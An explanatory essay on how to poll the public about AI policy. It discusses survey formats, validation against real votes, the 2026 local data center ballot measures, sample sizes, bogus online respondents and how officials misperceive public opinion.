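An AI bill with an attractive name could gain a lot of support from respondents who are guessing. Suppose two-thirds of voters have a real view of the bill and divide evenly, while the other third have never heard of it and guess from its name, with 80% in favor. The poll will show about 60% support, and the bill's entire lead will come from the guesses. Pollsters could check for guessing by adding an invented AI bill to the questionnaire. If 30% of respondents give an opinion on the invented bill, a similar share of the answers about an obscure real one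 are probably guesses.

Many people do not know how the technology works. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Respondents chose among three explanations of how systems like ChatGPT work, and some correct answers were paid. In the group that read no political message, 24% picked the right explanation, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. A parent can have a real view on whether chatbots should discuss suicide with children without knowing how a language model works, but the result is more worrying for questions about licensing or computing thresholds.

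### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Even people with firm views may understand a question differently from how the pollster meant it. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research group Second Raven used an Ipsos question to ask 500 US adults on October 30, 2025, whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, and others virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

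The larger difference was between people who thought only about AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered its effects on society, such as job losses.

| What respondents considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only (64%) | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society (36%) | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews cannot establish this because they took place after the question was asked. Someone who dislikes AI may mention job losses to explain an answer she gave for other reasons. A split-sample experiment could test the claim by asking half the respondents about AI in their own lives and the other half about AI in society.

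The two ways of thinking also cannot explain the original Ipsos poll, in which 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. In the new survey, 36% of respondents thought about society, and 39% of that group disagreed. No mixture of the two groups would produce 41% disagreement, so something else must have differed between the surveys, perhaps the sample or the answer options.

The finding still matters for policy questions because people can answer "Should the government regulate AI?" with different technologies in mind, such as a homework helper or an autonomous weapon. Questions about child safety or data centers are more specific, so their results should be easier to interpret.

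### Can a survey change the priorities it measures?

If people construct their priorities while answering, a format that makes them weigh goals against each other could change how important they say each goal is. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered an experiment in China to test this. Respondents rate the importance of traffic efficiency, traffic safety and the privacy of personal data, each from 1 to 9. Most then complete a short conjoint task, choosing twice between AI traffic systems that differ in efficiency, safety and the data they collect. A control group instead reads a neutral description of such systems. Everyone then rates the three goals again.

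The March 2026 registration lists the trial as in development, with an end date of December 31, and contains no results. Under the plan, 1,800 people would make the choices and 200 would be in the control group. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for two groups of 1,000, so the experiment could miss a small effect.

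If privacy became less important to people who made the choices, that would support the construction account, but there would be other possible explanations. They might have learned that giving up some privacy can make roads safer, or they might have wanted to justify a choice they had just made. A second survey some weeks later would help show whether the change of mind lasted.

In their main survey, Battiston and colleagues had some respondents read a fictitious politician's three-paragraph statement about AI and automation before saying whether politicians should intervene. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey a couple of months later, those differences were no longer detectable, which is about what Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts.

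Deliberative polls are meant to produce more considered opinions. Organizers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on AI chatbots in October 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. They mostly discussed how companies' chatbots should behave, such as whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations, so the results are weak evidence of which laws they would want. Deliberative polls also estimate what the public would think after a weekend of study, but a legislator facing an election soon needs to know what voters think without that study as well.

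### Which survey design best matched real votes?

Survey answers can also be tested against behavior. Answers that predict what people do must reflect something more lasting than a reaction to the question. Cavaillé and colleagues, for example, compared quadratic votes with donations and letters.

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, sex, origin, education and language skills, then voted by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used thousands of these decisions to estimate how much each characteristic mattered. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities invented applicants described by the same characteristics.

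They randomly assigned respondents to five designs. Some respondents saw each applicant described in a short paragraph (a vignette), and others in a conjoint table. Some judged one applicant at a time, and others two side by side. In four of the designs, respondents could accept or reject everyone, but in the fifth they had to choose one of two. The researchers also gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

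| Design | Average error in 21 effects, in points | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 |

The table with two applicants came closest to the real votes, in which rejection rates were about 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar Dutch applicants. It reproduced that gap almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet but showed no clear effect of origin, probably because respondents put less effort into it. With single paragraphs, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best design, and those respondents' answers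 can't show which characteristics mattered to them.

All the survey designs badly underestimated how often voters rejected applicants. The best one predicted that voters would reject 21% of applicants, but they had rejected 37%.

For AI policy, this suggests that a good conjoint experiment can show which features make a proposal more popular, but not whether the proposal would win a vote. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that safety mattered about four times as much as the choice of regulator is therefore more trustworthy than their finding that every combination of rules scored above neutral. They used a forced-choice task, a format that produced some large errors in Switzerland. The failure of the university sample is also a reason for caution about AI surveys that recruit whoever volunteers online. But the Swiss results may not carry over to AI policy, because Swiss voters were judging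 people, which is a familiar and partly emotional task. Nobody has yet voted on enough packages of AI rules to run the same test.

### Can an issue matter before politicians fight over it?

Few elections so far have offered voters a clear choice on AI safety, so we cannot tell from past votes how much voters care about it. Hanretty and colleagues designed a method for measuring how much voters care about such issues. In January 2018, 6,070 British respondents gave their own positions on seven issues from a list of 34, with five possible positions on each. They then chose between pairs of invented candidates who took positions on three of those seven issues.

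The researchers used the choices to place the five positions on a scale, so that a larger distance between two positions means that voters punish a candidate more for disagreeing. If *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the public at position *k* and *ψ<sub>k</sub>* is that position's place on the scale, then

importance = the sum, over all pairs of positions *k* and *m*, of *π<sub>k</sub>* × *π<sub>m</sub>* × |*ψ<sub>k</sub>* − *ψ<sub>m</sub>*|.

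Each issue's score is the average penalty that two randomly chosen citizens would impose on each other's views. Relations with the European Union scored 0.84, in the middle of the Brexit negotiations. The death penalty scored 0.85, although Britain had abolished it for murder in 1969 and no major party was campaigning on it. Answers to an open question about the most important issue had mainly reflected the news, with Europe at 31% and terrorism at 13% after three attacks in four months.

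If voters treat AI as they treat the death penalty, its low rank in polls on the most important issue would be weak evidence of how they would react once candidates disagreed about it. This is a guess, because none of the 34 issues was about AI.

Broad agreement also lowers the score. British voters heavily punished candidates who wanted to privatize the National Health Service, but because fewer than 5% of the public favored partial or full privatization, the issue scored only 0.41. The same would happen to a popular AI policy. With just two positions, the formula becomes 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × the distance between them, where *p* is the share of the public at one position. Suppose 90% want mandatory safety testing and the distance is 2. The score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.36. An issue that divides the public evenly, with a distance of only 1, scores 0.5, so it would rank higher even though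 voters would punish disagreement on testing twice as severely. The score is useful for predicting which issues could split the electorate, but it is a misleading measure of how much people would mind losing a policy that nearly everyone wants.

The candidates were also imaginary, and respondents knew nothing about them beyond three positions. In a real election, voters would weigh a candidate's position on AI against the candidate's party, record and personality.

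### Polls and ballot measures

In a ballot measure, voters' answers to a policy question have real consequences. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022), Jonathan Robinson of the data firm Catalist describes how he, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw compared about 200 state ballot results with estimates of state opinion on similar policies. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7, so more popular policies tended to get more votes. But large majorities in the opinion estimates shrank in the vote, whether the policy was liberal or conservative. In Nevada in 2016, an estimated 86% supported background checks for all gun sales, but 50.4% voted for a measure requiring them in most private sales.

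Robinson's main explanation for the gap between issue polls and ballot measure results is status quo bias. A ballot measure makes it plain that a yes vote will change the law, and people who are unsure or only mildly in favor become reluctant to vote yes. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested this in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* by adding phrases such as "changing from the current system" to survey questions. They conclude that the bias probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, and that the effect did not always go in the expected direction.

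Campaigns probably explain some of the rest. The blog Jabberwocking quotes a 2019 paper on Washington State, where voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. Washington's voters had heard a campaign against the 2018 measure, and support for it was 20 points lower there than among similar people in other states. There was no such gap for eleven other environmental policies.

Issue polls can still show which side has more support. The Hill reports that background check measures passed in three of the four states that voted on them. In Maine, 86% of voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections, and The Fulcrum notes that a national survey had found 79% support. A poll with 71% in favor of mandatory AI safety tests is decent evidence that the policy would start a campaign ahead, but weak evidence that it would get 71% of the vote, especially if technology companies paid for advertisements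 against it.

### The data center votes of 2026

In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on local measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. *Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Lundry (2026), counted 47 measures. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Bonatesta (2026) used a narrower count and found the same pattern in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Both list Harwood, North Dakota, as the only exception.

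The polls had got the direction right. In the Annenberg survey that summer, 81% of people who took a side opposed a local data center. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 73% preferred a local ban to data centers without AI rules, excluding those who were unsure.

The exact match with the 73% on Election Day is partly luck, because the towns that voted were not a random sample of the country. Many of them voted because a developer had planned a data center or residents had organized against one. The ballots also did not include an option like allowing data centers with guardrails, which beat the ban in the June poll.

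The majority for background checks in Nevada collapsed, but these majorities held up, possibly because status quo bias favored restrictions this time. A ban on data centers changes the law, but it leaves undeveloped land as it is. In Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected all 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them.

The size of the majority varied with the question, as it does in polls.

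| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, on financial guarantees from developers, passed with 87%. Different towns voted on different types of measure, so the table does not isolate the effect of wording. But earlier votes in 2026 fit the pattern. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring voter approval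 for large tax districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). That rule covers more than data centers.

Answers also depend on how close the data center would be. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. A national question would have been a poor forecast of a local vote. An old poll would have been a poor forecast too. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans would welcome a data center nearby, about three times the 14% who supported one in Annenberg's survey nine or ten months later. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

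These votes show that people will act on some AI-related opinions. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, and about 80% voted to overturn them even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through over the summer. But in a late October survey by TrueDot.ai, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI itself. A federal testing requirement involves no local construction and doesn't affect electricity bills, so the votes shouldn't be read as a mandate for AI safety rules.

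### From wanting a policy to signing a petition

The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the closest test for AI policy itself. Among the 3,304 people who read no political statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. Everyone in the survey could then choose one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. An optimistic petition supported the technology, a pessimistic one called for protecting workers, and a balanced one did both. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one. Around 3% signed, or about one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

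Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition next to the question, so the link came at the end, after more questions. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey and adding a name to a public page. Even 3% can matter in politics. The researchers calculate that this rate would produce 6.8 million signatures across the US population.

The people who actually signed a petition also had a different mix of views. Among respondents who read no statement and chose a petition, 27% chose the optimistic one and 36% the balanced one. Of the real signatures, 12% were for the optimistic petition and 52% for the balanced one. Some of this difference may come from the statements that other respondents had read, which moved people toward the balanced petition. The researchers could not check this because they could not link signatures to individual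 respondents.

Stated support and willingness to act could even move in opposite directions. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign any petition by 3.5. An advocacy group that tested the statement by asking only about support would have considered it a success.

The petitions were about jobs and technological progress, and the survey predates the data center backlash by more than a year. Willingness to act on AI may have grown since then, and petitions about children or catastrophic risk might attract more or less support. Still, the experiment is good evidence that when a majority favors "intervention", few of those people will do something about it the same day.

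### Did data centers change votes for Congress?

The same November election shows how hard it is to learn voters' reasons by asking them. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in their choice of a candidate for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites this figure to argue that the issue mattered a great deal. But government corruption and the cost of living each reached about 90% on the same question, and in an NBC poll the month before, only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

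TrueDot tested the effect of question format in a survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI has an interest in the lower number, but because voters were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference can still be attributed to the question format.

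Neither figure measures influence directly. Hanretty and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are poor judges of how much weight they give different issues, because much of the weighing is unconscious. Campaign results are also inconclusive. Lundry points to candidates who ran against data centers and won, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, while Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Candidates choose their advertisements partly based on how their race is going, so these results don't show how the same candidates would have done with a different message.

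## Which format should a policymaker use for which decision?

A senator deciding how to vote on an AI bill needs to know whether voters favor it, while a committee chair deciding whether to give the bill a hearing needs to know whether voters would rather see the time spent on something else. A single survey question rarely measures both. The table suggests a format for each of six common decisions, along with the format's main error and a way to check for it.

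| Decision | Suitable format | Main error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a proposal meet broad opposition? | Support-or-oppose question with arguments from both sides, plus a scale of how acceptable the proposal is | One-sided wording | Give half of the sample a version that opponents wrote |
| Which of two live bills do people prefer? | Forced choice between the bills | Hidden "neither" and "don't know" answers | Offer both answers, and ask about each bill separately |
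| Does AI deserve scarce legislative time? | Best-worst scaling that mixes AI with rival issues | A list that splits some issues and merges others | Show AI as one item to half of the sample and as several to the rest |
| How should a regulator divide its budget? | Budget allocation | Spreading money evenly over whatever lines appear | Vary the number of lines |
| Which features should a law combine? | Conjoint experiment with two packages side by side | Mistaking an average effect for a majority preference | Report the pairs that differ in only one feature |
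| Will voters act on the issue? | Importance question or quadratic voting | Overstated willingness to act | Offer a real chance to donate, sign or write |

A sponsor who fears a backlash should look at how many people find a proposal unacceptable, as well as how many oppose it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured both for a proposal to require tests of AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan. It found 79% in favor and 20% opposed. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, 15% at 5, and 15% below 5. At least 9% therefore favored the proposal but found it no better than tolerable. Their support could fade in a campaign, but few people seem hostile to the proposal at the outset.

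A forced-choice question works well when a legislature is choosing between two bills, because it gives respondents the same choice. It is still useful to ask about each bill separately, since the bill that respondents prefer may lack majority support.

To decide how to spend legislative time, a policymaker should use a survey that lists the issues competing for that time. A commerce committee cannot take up abortion or the war with Iran, so it learns little from AI's rank among all national issues. It needs to know how AI safety testing compares with issues such as data privacy and airline refunds. Party leaders who plan the whole calendar need the longer list. Best-worst scaling works for either list, and random answers distort it less than they distort a plain ranking.

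A budget question can tell a regulator which work people value most, but staff will have to set the amounts.

Conjoint experiments suit decisions about which features to combine in a law. In Switzerland, the version that let people reject both packages produced results closest to real votes. But the results of such an experiment may not last. Lundgren and Tallberg compare reactions to AI with reactions to nuclear energy, where people's preferences have been highly sensitive to perceived risks and prominent events. A legislator should therefore repeat the experiment after a serious AI accident.

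### A model survey on mandatory safety testing

The Program for Public Consultation's (2024) questionnaire is a good starting point for a Senate committee that wants to know whether the public would back mandatory safety testing of the most advanced AI models. Respondents judged five arguments for the program's testing proposal and five against before giving a verdict. The program calls this method a "policymaking simulation", and experts on each side of the debate review the text.

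Between 77% and 84% of respondents found the arguments for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, so many people must have found both sides convincing. They may have taken the arguments seriously, or they may tend to agree with whatever they read.

The committee would need to change some details. An argument for testing always came first, and the introduction compared AI tests with drug tests, which probably helped the proposal. Almost no answers counted as "don't know", although 31% of respondents had heard only a little or nothing about recent developments in AI. The proposal also concerned programs that make decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, regardless of the programs' general abilities.

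A supporter and an opponent of mandatory testing should agree on the new wording, as a supporter and a critic did for the September 2024 poll on SB 1047. Their draft might read:

> One proposal would require companies to test their most advanced AI models before release, to see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. An independent body would review the results and could delay the release. Supporters say that competing companies may cut corners on safety, and that some harms would be impossible to undo. Opponents say that testing would delay useful products, and that smaller companies could not afford it. Do you support this proposal, do you oppose it, or don't you know?

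Half of the respondents would see the opponents' arguments first. The pollster would randomly assign each person to one of four versions.

| Version | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question above | Direction of opinion after hearing both sides |
| B | Answer it without the arguments | Effect of the arguments |
| C | Choose between required and voluntary testing, or "don't know", after arguments for each | Support for testing against its likeliest rival |
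| D | Mark the most and least important of 13 matters before the committee, four at a time | Priority |

Every respondent would also say how much they had heard about AI testing and how important the issue was to them personally. At the end, they could write a comment for the pollster to forward to the committee, which would be a small test of who will act on their views.

The two sides should also agree in advance on what the results would mean, for example that support of at least 55% in version A counts as public backing. Otherwise the losing side will be tempted to find fault with wording it approved.

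### How many people does it take?

To detect a difference of *d* between two versions, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

respondents, where *p* is the typical level of support. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. With *p* at 50% and *d* at 5 points, *n* is about 1,570, so the four versions need 6,280 people.

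A 1,000-person poll split in half has only 500 people per version, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. If such a poll finds no significant difference, the wording could still change the result by 5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference within a subgroup, such as Republicans, requires 1,570 members of that subgroup for each version.

Weighting increases the sample sizes needed. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a margin of error of 2.1 points for 3,969 likely voters, the same as for a simple random sample of about 2,200. If the committee's survey lost as much precision to weighting, it would need about 2,860 people per version. A committee that can't afford this should test fewer versions rather than reduce the sample for all four.

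About a month later, the pollster would interview the same people again. A random half would get the same version, to show how stable their answers are, and the other half would get a different one, to show whether the format changes what a given person says. Many people will not come back. In the quadratic voting experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 44% of the original respondents completed the later tasks. At that rate, about 345 people would answer version A twice, enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share who repeat their answer. If most of the people who switch had heard little about AI testing, the committee will know to treat answers from people like them with caution.

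### What to look for in a published poll

Most policymakers will never commission a survey like this and will have to judge other people's polls. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists facts that pollsters should disclose and covers several of the points below.

- Full question text. A summary such as "voters support AI safety" can describe very different questions. If the pollster has not published the exact wording, the percentage is close to useless.
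- Question order. AAPOR asks for any earlier material that could have influenced the answers, such as the California Chamber of Commerce's question about investment and jobs just before its question on SB 1047.
- Sponsor. AAPOR wants pollsters to name the original funder too, if that is someone else. Sponsors also choose how to summarize results. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from an advocacy group, says voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment." But in the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026, voters preferred guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
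- Alternatives offered. A policy that beats "no regulation" might lose to a milder rule that the pollster left out.
- Unsure answers. It matters whether respondents could say "don't know" and whether the published percentages include those who did. If 45% support a bill, 30% oppose it and 25% are unsure, dropping the unsure turns 45% into 60%.
- Source of respondents. A random sample from a list of addresses is very different from a panel that anyone can join for a reward.

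### Who is answering?

Many AI polls use opt-in panels, which people join themselves. Some members are bogus respondents, who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect rewards. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing them from a sample of 11,114 US adults. The sample came from a marketplace run by Cint, which has supplied respondents to the AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation.

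One way to screen respondents was to ask trap questions. Among respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. A second way was to use a commercial screening system that looks for careless answers and signs of fraud. A third was to ask for names and addresses and keep only people who appeared in a national voter database.

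| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial screening | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Checking respondents against the voter database made the data worse because many careful respondents refused to give their address, while some bogus ones supplied details that matched a real voter. Trap questions helped a lot but did not solve the problem. All three methods also made the sample's reported presidential vote less accurate, because the bogus responses had masked a surplus of Harris voters.

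Bogus respondents can't explain the largest majorities for AI regulation. If 18% of the Program for Public Consultation's sample had been bogus and all of those respondents had favored mandatory testing, support among everyone else would still have been (79% − 18%) ÷ 82%, or about 74%. Bogus respondents can distort small percentages much more. In the Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy explains that opt-in polls can match random samples on the opinions of all adults but have given wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviors and beliefs. A headline about the few young voters who call AI their top issue is therefore especially suspect.

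In April 2025 the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov polling, claiming that monthly church attendance in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, with growth among the young. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that YouGov later found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data. The society retracted the report in March 2026. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which uses a random sample of British households, finds that weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, with no revival among young people.

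AI could make survey fraud cheaper. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered survey questions like a human, and warned in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that language models endanger online surveys. So far there is little sign of such agents in ordinary samples. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and his colleagues. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to come from a machine. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about 16% of 400 responses did. The suspicious answers were poor, while the chatbots that the team tested did better than humans on most measures, which suggests that old-fashioned scripts produced the suspicious answers.

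Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which Gordon also co-wrote, argues that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that tracks its members over time. Organized fraud by humans looks like the bigger problem for now, but in the spring Gordon would not predict how things would look even a couple of months ahead.

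Some companies ask an AI model what the public thinks instead of surveying people. Kennedy says studies have found that these estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. They would therefore mislead a legislator who wants to know how divided voters are on AI. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) requires researchers to identify such responses as AI-generated and says that the word "poll" implies human respondents.

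### What officials think the public wants

Politicians who ignore polls still have beliefs about public opinion, which can be badly wrong. In 2014, Broockman and Skovron asked candidates for state legislatures, many of them already in office, to estimate opinion in their own districts, and compared the estimates with a large national survey (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018).

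| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |

Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions on all seven issues, and Republicans did so more. A likely reason is that they hear more from Republicans. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact Republican members.

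The politicians had to estimate what residents thought about background checks, and they were wrong. Their mistake is easier to understand given Nevada's near-even vote on the issue in 2016, since some may have been thinking of how it would fare in a campaign.

Officials could err in a different direction on AI. Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public*, an interview about research on unelected elites, describes a persistent tendency to believe that the public shares one's own views. Safety mattered less to the well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so officials who resemble them may underestimate how much the public values safety.

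A poll can influence politicians if they look at it. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll, or a few dozen calls from constituents, changed how legislators voted. But in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to view their constituents' opinions online. Only 11% did so in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who looked were no better at judging local opinion afterward. An adviser with good data on AI testing should probably show a legislator one relevant number shortly before a vote rather than rely on a website.

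### When the public knows little

Some people would ignore polls on AI policy altogether. Many voters have barely thought about the subject, and support for SB 1047 depended heavily on how pollsters described it. They argue that poll percentages make guesses look authoritative, and that a legislator who follows them is following whoever wrote the question. In their view, better samples would not help, because many respondents would still know too little about the subject.

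The usual reply is that officials would otherwise hear mainly from organized interests. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap left by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until the 1990s. Public consultations have been a poor substitute. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), and policymakers did not appear responsive to those who did.

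This reply is weaker than it looks, because the same organized interests pay for many of the polls. A legislator who reads only the Chamber of Commerce's survey is still hearing from an interest group. Polls are an independent source only if both sides had a say in the wording, or if several sponsors with opposing interests find the same thing.

The objection also applies to some questions much more than others. Voters can say what they want to be protected from and what they would give up for it, but they can't say whether a law should cover models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a majority for any particular threshold would mean very little. A committee could ask the public whether a lower risk of a biological attack is worth waiting six more months for new AI models, and ask engineers whether the proposed tests would lower that risk.
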